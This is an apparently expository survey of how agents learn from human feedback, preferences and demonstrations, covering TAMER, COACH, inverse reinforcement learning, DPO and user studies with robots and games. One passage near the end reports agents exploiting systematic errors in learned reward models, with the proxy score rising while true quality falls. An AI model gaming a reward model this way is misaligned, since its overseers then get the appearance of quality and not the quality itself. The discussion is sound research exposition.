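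If feedback is a form of communication, its meaning may depend on how well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants watched the dog walk to a goal three times. On the first two walks, depending on the group, it went straight through forbidden squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the roundabout route. On average, participants praised the first step of that walk if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and disapproved of it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response was 9.8 if the dog had previously crossed forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had always taken the roundabout route and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

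TAMER has no way to represent this, because H(s, a) gives one value for an action regardless of what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the agent might take in state s, weighted by how likely it is to take them. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the first, V is close to 0 and the second action has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent nearly always takes the third, V is close to 10 and the second action has an advantage of about −5. The advantage of the third action has meanwhile shrunk towards zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without doing any harm.

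COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) builds on this idea and needs no model of the trainer. After the agent takes action a and receives feedback f, it changes its parameters θ by

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s),

where α sets the size of the step and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in parameters that most increases the log-probability of the action just taken. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. With f = 1, this is the step that imitation would take if the agent's own action were a demonstration. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which means that no small change would improve it. The trainer cannot see the agent's probabilities, however, and has to estimate them by watching.

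The dog experiment is better evidence that human feedback matches the advantage in sign than in exact size. When a dog always takes the roundabout route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, but participants gave it clearly negative marks. They may have been comparing it partly with the best route, which they knew. COACH's convergence guarantee does not cover such feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a games controller to send −1, +1 or +4. The algorithm applied each signal to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. For −1 and +1 the weight faded within about a second, but for +4 it faded over several minutes, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once. The robot learned five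 behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes.

A TAMER agent learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer taught it to stay near a ball with many rapid rewards, and later gave it a single reward for staying. Because this reward was weaker, TAMER lowered its estimate of what staying was worth, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action. The trainer in these tests was one of the researchers, who knew the algorithms well, and the comparison was qualitative. The researchers also hand-designed the visual features to pick out the objects' colours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

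### Reward as a way of pointing

Some people use the reward button to tell the agent what to do next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. They could click anywhere to send a positive or negative message, or click on an object to send a message about that object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so the reward could only mean that she should pick it up. The RL algorithm did not use the information about which object was clicked and applied the message to Sophie's most recent action.

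Seventeen of the participants still taught the task successfully. The reward was not entirely human, because Sophie also lost a point automatically for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. When people reward an object in advance, they are trying to show the agent its next action, as they would in a demonstration, but the reward signal cannot specify an action. If the interface let them point, the agent would learn more from the same effort.

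The study also found that rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, which complicates the idea that praise fades as the agent improves. Thomaz and colleagues think that people gave more feedback once they saw that it worked. An algorithm that treats feedback as an exact measure of the advantage will therefore learn incorrectly from some trainers, just as TAMER does from those who raise their standards.

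### Learning a reward from preferences

A person can avoid choosing a number altogether by comparing two runs. Raising her standards then matters less, because she applies the same standard to both runs. She also doesn't have to react within a fraction of a second. The usual way to turn such preferences into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model r̂ assigns a number to each step, and R̂(τ) is the sum of these numbers over a trajectory. The predicted probability that the person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

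P(τ₁ preferred) = exp R̂(τ₁) / (exp R̂(τ₁) + exp R̂(τ₂)).

Suppose the reward model gives a robot arm 1 point for each cup it shelves and subtracts 0.1 each time it hits the furniture. In the first run, the arm shelves two cups and hits the furniture twice, scoring 1.8. In the second, it shelves one cup and also hits the furniture twice, scoring 0.8. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the person will prefer the first run with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. Training minimises the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if she chooses the first run and 1.31 if she chooses the second, so an unexpected answer changes the reward model more. An RL algorithm then trains the policy to maximise the reward model's output.

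The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. If both clips last 50 steps, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step adds 5 to each total and leaves every prediction unchanged. But in a task that ends when the agent succeeds, the same constant adds more reward to longer runs, so the agent may again have a reason to put off finishing. Designers cannot detect this error by comparing clips of equal length, so they have to set the constant some other way or include runs of different lengths.

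In 2025, people compared language-model answers for Skywork-Reward-V2 at a pace that would give each person between 96 and 2,880 comparisons in an eight-hour day. A reward model trained on such comparisons can then score any number of new answers without asking the person again, whereas a COACH agent stops improving when its trainer leaves. However, language models first learn by imitating human text, so they don't learn from human reward alone.

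### What judging spares the person

A person can judge how well an agent does a task without being able to do it themselves. Knox and Stone mention flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, and controlling robots with more moving parts than a simple control panel can handle. Most people could still tell whether the helicopter was flying steadily. The four Mountain Car trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the fifteen who had one.

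The interface can also stay the same across tasks. Two keys were enough for both Tetris and Mountain Car, whereas demonstrating them would take different controls. Knox and Stone speculate that judging also takes less mental effort than demonstrating, but their experiments did not measure this.

The trainer also sees what the agent has learned so far. Someone watching the racing program would see it fall off the track and could respond to that. As with DAgger, the guidance covers the states the agent's own policy reaches.

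### What the agent never tries

The person can reward only what the agent does, so even if they know exactly what it should do instead, they have no way of telling it. If success takes a long sequence of unusual actions, the agent may never do anything worth approving. Learning from preferences alone failed in the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require this kind of exploration.

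A skilled trainer can avoid part of the problem. The TurtleBot's trainer first taught it to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and finally rewarded the whole sequence. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. By moving the ball, the trainer brought about the behaviour to be rewarded, which is close to giving a demonstration. A trainer can also reward small improvements, if the agent sometimes makes them and the trainer notices.

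Each judgement also carries little information. In the ten-step task with four possible actions at each step, it took an average of 2.5 judgements to replace one demonstrated step. With 100 possible actions, an agent that tried them one at a time until the person approved would need an average of 50.5 judgements per step. A demonstration would still show only one action per step, but that action would carry about 6.6 bits instead of 2. Agents that generalise from one action to similar ones need fewer judgements, and so do agents whose trainer can signal "better" as well as "right". If the agent has nothing to generalise from, the number of judgements needed to replace a demonstrated step grows in proportion to the number of possible actions. Human reward alone is therefore most practical where the agent has few actions to choose from, as in Mountain Car, or already tends to choose sensible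 ones.

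## Converting demonstrations into rewards, and rewards into demonstrations

Developers can convert demonstrations into rewards and rewards into demonstrations, but each conversion loses something different, so the two are not interchangeable. An algorithm can infer a reward from demonstrations, which RL then uses to train an agent. In the other direction, a developer can have an agent imitate its own best-rated attempts.

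### From demonstrations to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell describe all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Such a reward must satisfy

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

for every state s and action a. Here π(s) is the demonstrator's action, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a once and then following the demonstrator's policy. The condition means that no single departure from the demonstrator's choices pays. Unfortunately, a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, because every action is then worth 0. Ng and Russell get round this by looking for the reward that separates the demonstrated policy most widely from the alternatives.

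An agent can sometimes match an expert's performance without knowing the true reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns for a driver. If the agent's trips have the same average amount of each feature as the expert's, they earn the same average return whatever the weights are. But many policies can have the same averages, and this method gives no reason to prefer one of them.

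Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's averages and is otherwise as random as possible. It gives each trajectory τ the probability

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where f(τ) lists how much of each feature the trajectory contains, θ holds the weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible trajectories. The reward of a trajectory is θ · f(τ). Training raises the weight of a feature when the demonstrations contain more of it than the model expects, and lowers it when they contain less.

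If a driver has two possible routes and takes the coast road on three trips out of four, the best fit gives the coast road a reward about 1.1 (log 3) higher than the motorway's. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it would make the two routes equally likely. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about constant rewards in general. But if the driver takes the coast road every time, the fitted difference grows without limit unless the designer penalises large weights.

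Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They learned weights for 22 features of the roads and turns from a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8 percent of the distance driven. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.4 percent, so the map and the destination accounted for much of the accuracy. The test measured how well the model predicted the drivers' routes, but not whether the learned weights reflected their reasons for choosing them.

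### Two sizes of menu

When only two trajectories are possible, the maximum-entropy formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Jeon, Milli and Dragan build on this similarity in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, where they treat many kinds of guidance as a choice c from a set of options C:

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)), with the sum over all c′ in C.

R(c) is the reward of the behaviour that choice c represents, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The set of options, C, contains every possible trajectory when the person gives a demonstration, but only two when they make a comparison. Praise also fits this model if pressing "good" counts as choosing what the agent did over what the person expected it to do.

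Suppose the coast road is worth 2, the motorway 1 and a back road 0, and β is 1. The driver then demonstrates the coast road with probability 0.67 and, when asked to compare it with the motorway, prefers it with probability 0.73. An agent can use the same formula to learn about the reward from either the demonstration or the comparison.

If a person never errs, one demonstration is exactly equivalent to a set of comparisons in which the chosen trajectory wins or ties against every other possible trajectory. In a ten-step task with four actions per step, one demonstration therefore replaces 1,048,575 comparisons.

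The weak point is C, the set of options the person chose from. A comparison specifies this set, but an agent learning from a demonstration has to assume it. If a driver takes the coast road because she has not heard that the motorway is open, an agent that includes the motorway in C will wrongly infer that she dislikes it.

### One path, two goals

A robot might watch a person walk along a straight row of six tiles, with a door on the last one. One reward that explains the walk gives 10 points for reaching the door and subtracts 1 for each step. Another gives 1 point the first time the person enters each tile in the row and subtracts 2 for each step onto any other tile. The straight walk earns the highest possible return under both, 4 under the first and 6 under the second. The robot could not tell which reward is right even from a thousand recordings of the same walk.

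Now someone leaves a box on the fourth tile when the robot has reached the third. Going round the box takes five more steps, three of them onto tiles outside the row. Under the first reward, the robot earns 10 − 5 = 5 points for the detour and nothing for standing still, so it goes round. Under the second, it would lose 6 points on the three outside tiles and gain only 2 on the last two tiles of the row, so it stops in front of the box.

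A single demonstration with the box in place would settle the matter, as would a single preference between a clip of a robot going round the box and a clip of one waiting. More data from the situation without the box would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove more generally that, when demonstrators keep some randomness in their actions, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity about the reward.

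### What unlimited data leaves open

Some ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 point for each cup it shelves, and a designer adds 0.5 for picking up a cup and takes the 0.5 back when the arm shelves or drops it. Each shelved cup still brings in 1 point in total. This is potential shaping, which in general changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and Φ gives each state a number. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, except at the two ends. Shaping never changes which policies are optimal, in any environment, so a demonstrator who always acts optimally cannot reveal it.

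Comparing complete runs from the same starting point cannot reveal it either, because every total changes by the same amount, but comparing shorter clips can. If one clip ends with a cup in the gripper and the other with an empty gripper, both are worth 0 under the original reward, but the first is worth 0.5 under the shaped one. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the first clip will be chosen 50 percent of the time under the original reward and 62 percent of the time under the shaped one.

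*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to decide when such ambiguity matters. It groups together all the rewards that would produce identical data from a given source, even in unlimited amounts. One source is strictly less ambiguous than another if its groups subdivide the other's. A source's data is sufficient for a given purpose if rewards in the same group always lead to the same result. For an agent that only has to find an optimal policy, rewards that differ only by shaping meet this condition in every environment. The two rewards for the row of tiles meet it in the empty corridor, but not once the box is there.

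An agent can learn more about the goal from a demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes than from a perfect one. A perfect demonstrator reveals which actions are best, but not how much worse the others are. Skalse and colleagues also consider a demonstrator who takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A is the advantage under optimal behaviour. If such a demonstrator takes the better of two actions nine times in ten, an agent that knows β can infer that the actions' advantages differ by log 9 / β, or about 2.2 / β.

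Comparisons from someone who never errs likewise reveal only the order of the results. If a task has three possible results, the order does not show whether getting the middle one for sure is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. This can be inferred from the share of inconsistent answers, provided people err more often when the options are close in value.

### The reward inside an imitator

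Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is already a form of IRL. Their proof starts from inverse Q-learning, which learns a number Q(s, a) for every action and derives both a policy and a reward from these numbers. For text, where the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen word, the definitions are

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

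r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′).

V(s) is a softened version of the best Q available in state s. Inverse Q-learning maximises the total reward r of the demonstrated answer minus V(s₀), the softened value of everything the model could have written from the start. This difference is the logarithm of the maximum-entropy formula, with V(s₀) in place of log Z. Because V is zero for the finished answer, the difference expands to the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the states the answer passes through. This equals the sum of log π(a | s), which SFT maximises. The proof assumes no discounting of future rewards and no extra penalty on the reward.

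A fine-tuned model therefore contains a reward for every word. Since log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), the log-probability of a word is its reward plus a shaping term, and RL can use it directly. In practice this favours short answers, because log-probabilities are never positive. Ten words with a probability of 0.5 each get a total reward of −6.9, and twenty get −13.9. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that the model gave the same word halfway through SFT. A word whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second half of training gets a reward of 0.69, and one that fell from 0.2 to 0.1 gets −0.69.

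In one example, overtime pay is 1.2 times the normal rate. Changing the correct factor in a worked answer to 2.2 lowered the reward at the wrong digit and changed it little elsewhere. A person who judges whole answers would have to point at the digit to provide the same information.

Li and colleagues then trained four language models with RL on this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts as for SFT. GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to those of the SFT models in 55 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. Scores on a separate ten-point scale rose by 0.2 to 0.5. Without the halfway subtraction, the RL models lost to plain SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons. Language models wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so the experiment involved no direct human guidance.

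The SFT policy is already the best policy for the inferred reward, if RL also rewards it for keeping the right amount of randomness, so the gain must come from what the second stage does differently. That stage trains the model on its own answers and rewards it for moving further in the direction that the second half of SFT moved it, though neither adds any information about what people want.

A cruder conversion scores each new answer by its similarity to the demonstrated one. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) turn both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and use the cosine similarity of the two lists as the reward. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate of 26.3 percent on an instruction-following test, compared with 21.0 percent after SFT on the same data. SFT followed by RLSR reached 30.7 percent.

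Results on other tests were mixed. With a second dataset and a larger similarity model, the same language model's score on a mathematics test went from 25.0 percent before training to 24.9 percent after RL and 20.0 percent after SFT. In programming, it scored higher after SFT (65.2 percent) than after RL (62.8 percent). Rewarding similarity of meaning lets the agent vary its wording, but a program with one wrong symbol may mean nearly the same as the correct program and still fail.

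### Rankings built from demonstrations

A demonstrator's recordings usually differ in quality, and an agent can learn from a ranking of them what makes one better than another. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) trains a reward model to give higher total reward to higher-ranked demonstrations, then runs RL on that reward. If three recordings show an arm shelving one, two and three cups, with more cups ranked higher, the reward model may learn to count shelved cups. The agent can then get a higher reward by shelving four, which no one has demonstrated.

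An agent that imitated the three recordings would aim for a mixture of them, so the ranking adds information they lack. But the ranking is a human judgement, so T-REX is closer to a combination of demonstrations and preferences than to a conversion of demonstrations into rewards. The ranking may also be ambiguous. If the better runs were also longer, a reward for staying in motion would fit the ranking as well as a reward for shelving cups.

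D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) does without the person's ranking. It trains an imitator on unranked demonstrations, makes it act with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. This produces any number of ranked pairs at no cost to the person. Where the assumption holds, the reward model learns what distinguishes competent behaviour from clumsy behaviour. It cannot learn from noise alone that the demonstrator has a bad habit, because less noise brings the agent closer to that habit. (Systems for Atari games have also generated preference labels automatically from demonstrations.)

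### Turning ratings into demonstrations

To convert rewards into demonstrations, the developer has the agent attempt each task several times, keeps the attempts a judge rates highest, and trains the agent to imitate them. This requires no model of the person. Reward-weighted imitation instead weights each attempt in proportion to its reward, so training minimises the average of −R(τ) log π(τ). Keeping only the successes is the special case where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

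*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows how imitating a policy's successful attempts relates to RL. Suppose the original policy succeeds in a fraction c of its attempts, and training multiplies the probability of a given successful attempt by u. If the new policy succeeds only in ways the old one could, its success rate is c times the average of u over the old successes. Since u is always at least 1 + log u, the new success rate is at least c times the average of 1 + log u over those successes. Imitating them raises this lower bound.

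The two quantities are equal when u is 1 and differ more as the policy changes. If the agent starts with a 20 percent success rate and training makes every successful attempt five times as likely, it succeeds every time, but the bound gives only 0.2 × (1 + log 5), or 52 percent. Imitating a fixed batch of successes therefore approximates RL well for small policy changes but poorly for large ones. Collecting a new batch from the improved policy makes the approximation good again, but the judge has to rate the new attempts.

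Imitation also weights its examples differently from RL. If imitation is treated as a form of RL, a demonstrated answer gets a reward of 1/π, where π is the model's current probability of producing it. An answer with probability 0.001 gets a reward of 1,000, and one with probability 0.5 gets 2. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) cancels this weighting by multiplying each example's loss by π. One model averaged 12.6 percent on five tests before fine-tuning. After training on 100,000 worked mathematical solutions, it averaged 19.2 percent with ordinary SFT and 26.0 percent with DFT.

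But on medical questions, with a different model and 10,000 examples, DFT lowered the average from 31.4 to 29.2 percent, while SFT raised it to 33.4. DFT's reweighting concentrates training on answers to which the model already assigns a high probability, so it gives almost no weight to unfamiliar facts, from which the model could learn the most. When *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* added a penalty for moving away from the original model, the averages rose to 30.5 percent in mathematics and 42.0 percent in medicine. The most useful demonstrations are those the agent would not have produced itself, and these are also the least similar to its own best-rated attempts.

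### What the bad attempts contained

A filter that keeps only good attempts discards every negative judgement. If a state has four possible actions and only one is right, disapproval of the other three identifies the right one before the agent has tried it. The filter would discard all three attempts and leave the agent with nothing to imitate. COACH, which makes an action less likely after criticism, would use the disapprovals.

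Discarding failures also loses much of the information when the agent is already competent. If the agent succeeds nine times in ten, a success carries only 0.15 bits of information because it is expected, while a failure carries 3.3 bits. Failures are a tenth of the attempts but account for about 71 percent of the information in the verdicts. Filtering does lower the probability of bad actions indirectly, since probabilities must add up to 1, but the imitator cannot distinguish an action the judge rejected from one the agent never tried.

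The imitator may also copy behavior that the judge didn't evaluate. If a robot arm knocks a chair and then shelves a cup, and the judge considers only the cup, the imitator learns to knock the chair too. Weighting attempts by a finer reward helps. A negative reward could also help, but simply using one as a weight in the imitation loss is dangerous, because −log π has no upper limit and training can keep lowering the probability of a bad answer indefinitely.

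Correct demonstrations can sometimes replace labeled mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies verifiers, which are models that check each step of a solution. Training one normally requires someone to mark the first wrong step. But if each problem has only a few correct solutions and an expert supplies all of them, no one has to mark anything, because any step that departs from every listed solution is wrong. One demonstration is therefore enough to provide a perfect verifier for the ten-step task. This doesn't work for essay questions, which have too many correct answers to list.

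### Why the longer route can win

A developer can use preferences to train a language model either by fitting a reward model and then running RL, or by adjusting the policy without a reward model until its own probabilities explain the preferences. The best-known method of the second kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that under idealised conditions both methods produce the same policy.

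Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and a reward model scores them 1 and 0. RL with a bonus for randomness produces a policy that chooses each answer with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the difference between their logarithms is 1, the same as the difference between the scores. The policy therefore assigns each possible preference the same probability as the reward model does. If the available reward models correspond one to one with the available policies, RL on the best-fitting reward model must produce the best-fitting policy.

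The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum at every stage. When RL also has to keep the policy close to a reference model, the proof assumes that the network can represent the best policy. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrations. SPIN treats each demonstrated answer as preferable to one of the model's own, and in a linear version its average update is identical to that of SFT. Training with a reward model cannot add information either, because the agent's new attempts contain no new human judgements and the reward model that scores them learned from the old ones.

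In practice, training through a reward model still works better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, using human preferences. They used DPO throughout so that any difference would not be due to the optimiser. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries for each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The reward model had the same starting point as the policy and was trained on the same preferences. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version scored roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline version, whether they used all the preference data or a fraction of it.

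Several explanations did not fit the results. A second pass of ordinary DPO did not close the gap, so the number of training steps was not the cause. Nearly tripling the number of posts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Swamy and colleagues also tried training data in which all the summaries came from the SFT model and GPT-4o picked the better ones. Online training from the SFT model then only roughly matched ordinary DPO, but online training from the DPO model still improved that model. More varied data for the reward model therefore does not seem to be the whole explanation.

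Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from less data. The reward model finds a simple rule that explains the preferences, and RL then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas direct training has to search among all policies. In their maze comparison, an agent can learn the reward just by seeing that runs which reach the exit without passing through a wall are better than all others, but to learn the policy directly, it needs data about the right direction in every cell.

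If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is no simpler than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, online training added about one percentage point at most. When they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, online training added nothing. Judging by ROUGE-L is no simpler than writing, because the judge needs to know the reference summary, and a writer who knows it can copy it.

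The explanation also fits a second result. A reward model whose score had to be a sum of word-by-word log-probabilities, like a policy's, predicted human preferences less well than one that could score the whole summary freely. The terms of such a sum are Q-values, which already account for everything that may follow each word. The reward that Li and colleagues extract from an SFT model also has this form. It can guide further practice, but it is probably no easier to learn than the policy it comes from.

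A reward model can therefore get more out of the same human judgements. However, *Humanline* (2025) notes that online training, though it can achieve better results, takes more computation and time and is less stable.

### When judging is not simpler

The argument assumes that judging is simpler than producing, that training finds the simple rule, and that the rule is right. The evidence for the first assumption comes mostly from experiments on summaries. Swamy and colleagues found that a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries about as well as a large one. That could mean judging summaries is simple, but the preferences might also have been too noisy for a larger model to do better. The two-word test has a similar weakness, since very short summaries leave less room for any method to improve.

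Facts are a harder case, because a model can check the date of a battle only if it knows the date, and then it could have given the date itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments with invented facts, models verified better than they generated, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts. It also cites earlier work that found no such gap on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models generated better than they verified.

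The third premise is the most open to challenge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a judge must be accurate, use few resources and be hard to fool, and that only formal domains such as proofs, running programs and games have such judges. In its simulation, a judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality picked the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096 and achieved 50.2 percent of the gain from a perfect judge. These random errors waste effort but do no harm. A learned reward model also makes systematic errors, which an agent can exploit. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. A simple rule is easy to learn from few preferences, but if the simplest rule that fits them is "longer summaries are better", RL will find the policies that are optimal under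 that rule.

A learned judge also doesn't need human reward. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which trains verifiers for robots, draws on a theoretical result about experts who solve the same task in different ways. An imitating agent's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/√n with n demonstrations, while with a verifier it can shrink as 1/n. At those rates, a hundred times as much data cuts the shortfall by a factor of 10 with imitation and 100 with a verifier. But Joshi and colleagues obtained the faster rate from correct demonstrations alone, using a learner that infers which answers are right instead of copying how often the expert gives each one. At least part of the advantage therefore comes from learning a rule for good answers, which an agent can do from either demonstrations or rewards if the set of possible rules is small enough.

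## Experiments that compare demonstrations with human reward

Few experiments have people teach the same task with both demonstrations and reward, and those that do differ in what they hold equal. Researchers can give both methods the same number of attempts, minutes or examples, and each choice can favour one method. For example, a minute of demonstration provides an action for every time step, but the amount of feedback from a minute of judging depends on how often the agent does something the person can usefully judge.

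### Sixteen students and two games

In the 2011 pilot study by Knox and colleagues, 16 undergraduates in a first-semester computer science course taught agents to play two games. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 300 time steps. The second game was Mountain Car, with a limit of 500 steps per attempt. Three students did not finish it, which left 13.

Every student taught each game both ways, with a practice session before each. To demonstrate, they steered with the keyboard. To give feedback, they watched the agent and pressed one key to reward it or another to punish it, with faster pressing counting as stronger feedback. Both agents used k-nearest neighbours, a method that looks up the recorded situations most similar to the current one. The agent taught by demonstration copied what the student had done in those situations, while the other, a TAMER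 agent, used those situations to predict the student's approval. Neither agent received the game's own score. Because the agents learned in such similar ways, the difference in their results probably comes from the teaching.

After each attempt, Knox and colleagues froze the policy and ran it 1,000 times. Agents taught by demonstration did better on average in both games. Comparing the methods by number of attempts may have favored demonstration in Cart Pole. A good player keeps the pole up longer and so records more steps, while an untrained agent drops it early and leaves the trainer little to judge. In Mountain Car, however, good driving ends the attempt sooner, and the agents taught by demonstration still did better even though their demonstrators recorded fewer steps.

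A simulated coin toss decided which method each student used first, but feedback came first for 14 of the 16 students in Cart Pole and 9 of the 13 in Mountain Car. When only the results from each student's second method are compared, the gap between the methods almost disappears. Feedback did better in both games when it came second, perhaps because the students had already played the game themselves. Demonstration did slightly better in Mountain Car when it came second but much worse in Cart Pole. Only two students taught Cart Pole by demonstration first and feedback second, and one unusually good or bad teacher among them could produce the whole effect. Knox and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was so small.

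The trainers' preparation may also affect how well feedback works. After 11 students had finished, the researchers began telling the remaining five to give feedback often. Feedback then worked better in both games, but so did demonstration. Since the advice did not apply to demonstration, the last five students may have been better teachers. In Knox and Stone's 2009 Mountain Car experiment, the trainers had more preparation and heard high scores announced. During teaching, their agents came much closer to the level of the 2011 demonstrators but did not reach it.

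### What the pilot study predicted

Knox and colleagues had listed in advance what they expected each method to be good at.

| Method | Expected strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Better learning, because the teacher supplies the action | Higher average performance in both games |
| Demonstration | Fewer bad attempts early on | Unclear, since demonstration did better throughout |
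| Demonstration | Familiar controls | No direct test, but students seemed to need less preparation |
| Feedback | The same keys for any task, even one too complex to control by hand | No test, since both games had simple controls |
| Feedback | Less skill needed at the task | Tentative evidence against |
| Feedback | Less mental effort | No measurement |
| Feedback | The trainer sees what the agent has learned | True in Mountain Car but not in Cart Pole |

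Feedback worked better from students who had already demonstrated the game, which is evidence against the prediction about skill. Knox and colleagues suspect that a newcomer finds a good strategy more easily by playing than by judging, and they recommend that trainers first play the task or watch someone do it well. Judging may still require less knowledge of the controls, because a trainer does not need to know what each movement of them will do. The study could not show this advantage because the effect of each key was obvious in both games.

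To test the last prediction, the researchers compared performance during teaching (for demonstrations, the student's own play) with the trained policy's performance afterwards. In Mountain Car, policies trained by feedback did about as well as they had during teaching, while policies trained by demonstration did much worse than the demonstrations. In Cart Pole, policies trained by feedback did better than they had during teaching, and policies trained by demonstration did worse than the demonstrations by about the same amount. Apart from random variation between attempts, only the policies trained by demonstration did worse than during teaching.

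Compounding errors could explain the fall after demonstrations, as could a policy too simple to reproduce what the student did. Because of this fall, someone who has just demonstrated a game well is likely to overestimate the agent. The improvement after feedback in Cart Pole is harder to explain. The policy has learned from more key presses by the end of an attempt than it had while playing, but this does not seem to explain the improvement, because the next attempt should then have been better by the same amount, and it was not.

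### Ten minutes each with a robot

Suay (2016) avoided two weaknesses of the pilot study by giving each method the same amount of time and rotating their order. Thirty-one people taught a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to clear crawling toy insects from a table. The robot could sweep an insect within reach with a brush in its left hand, pick one up with a magnet in its right hand, or wait. Six participants described themselves as expert roboticists and 14 as novices, and the other 11 had no background in robotics. Every participant spent ten minutes on each of three methods.

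In interactive RL, the participant rewarded or punished the robot's last action. The participant could also narrow its choice of next action, though not to a single one, so the teaching did not rely on reward alone. In Confidence-Based Autonomy, the robot asked which action to take when it was unsure, and the participant could also correct an action it had already chosen. Like DAgger, this is a form of demonstration in which the person says what to do in situations the robot encounters. In Behavior Networks, the participant moved the robot's arms through the task, and the robot inferred which events had to come before each action.

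Participants taught sweeping and picking up most accurately by naming actions, and next most accurately with interactive RL. Nobody taught sweeping successfully by moving the arms. Behavior Networks produced the most accurate waiting, but only because a robot that had learned nothing waited. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of success here because a robot that always waited would be correct in 77.1 percent of positions without ever touching an insect, whereas the best robot trained with interactive RL scored about 22 percent.

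That low score has as much to do with the learner as with the teaching. Picking up took about 9 seconds, sweeping about 5 and waiting 1, so a robot that used all three equally often would complete about 120 actions in ten minutes. The RL algorithm divided the camera image into 100 rectangles and learned about each separately, which made 300 combinations of rectangle and action. Most participants therefore could not have judged every combination even once. The learner in Confidence-Based Autonomy fitted smooth regions to its examples, so it could choose actions in places where nobody had taught it. Suay was therefore comparing a learner that generalises with one that doesn't. The pilot study had avoided this problem by using the same learning method for both kinds of teaching.

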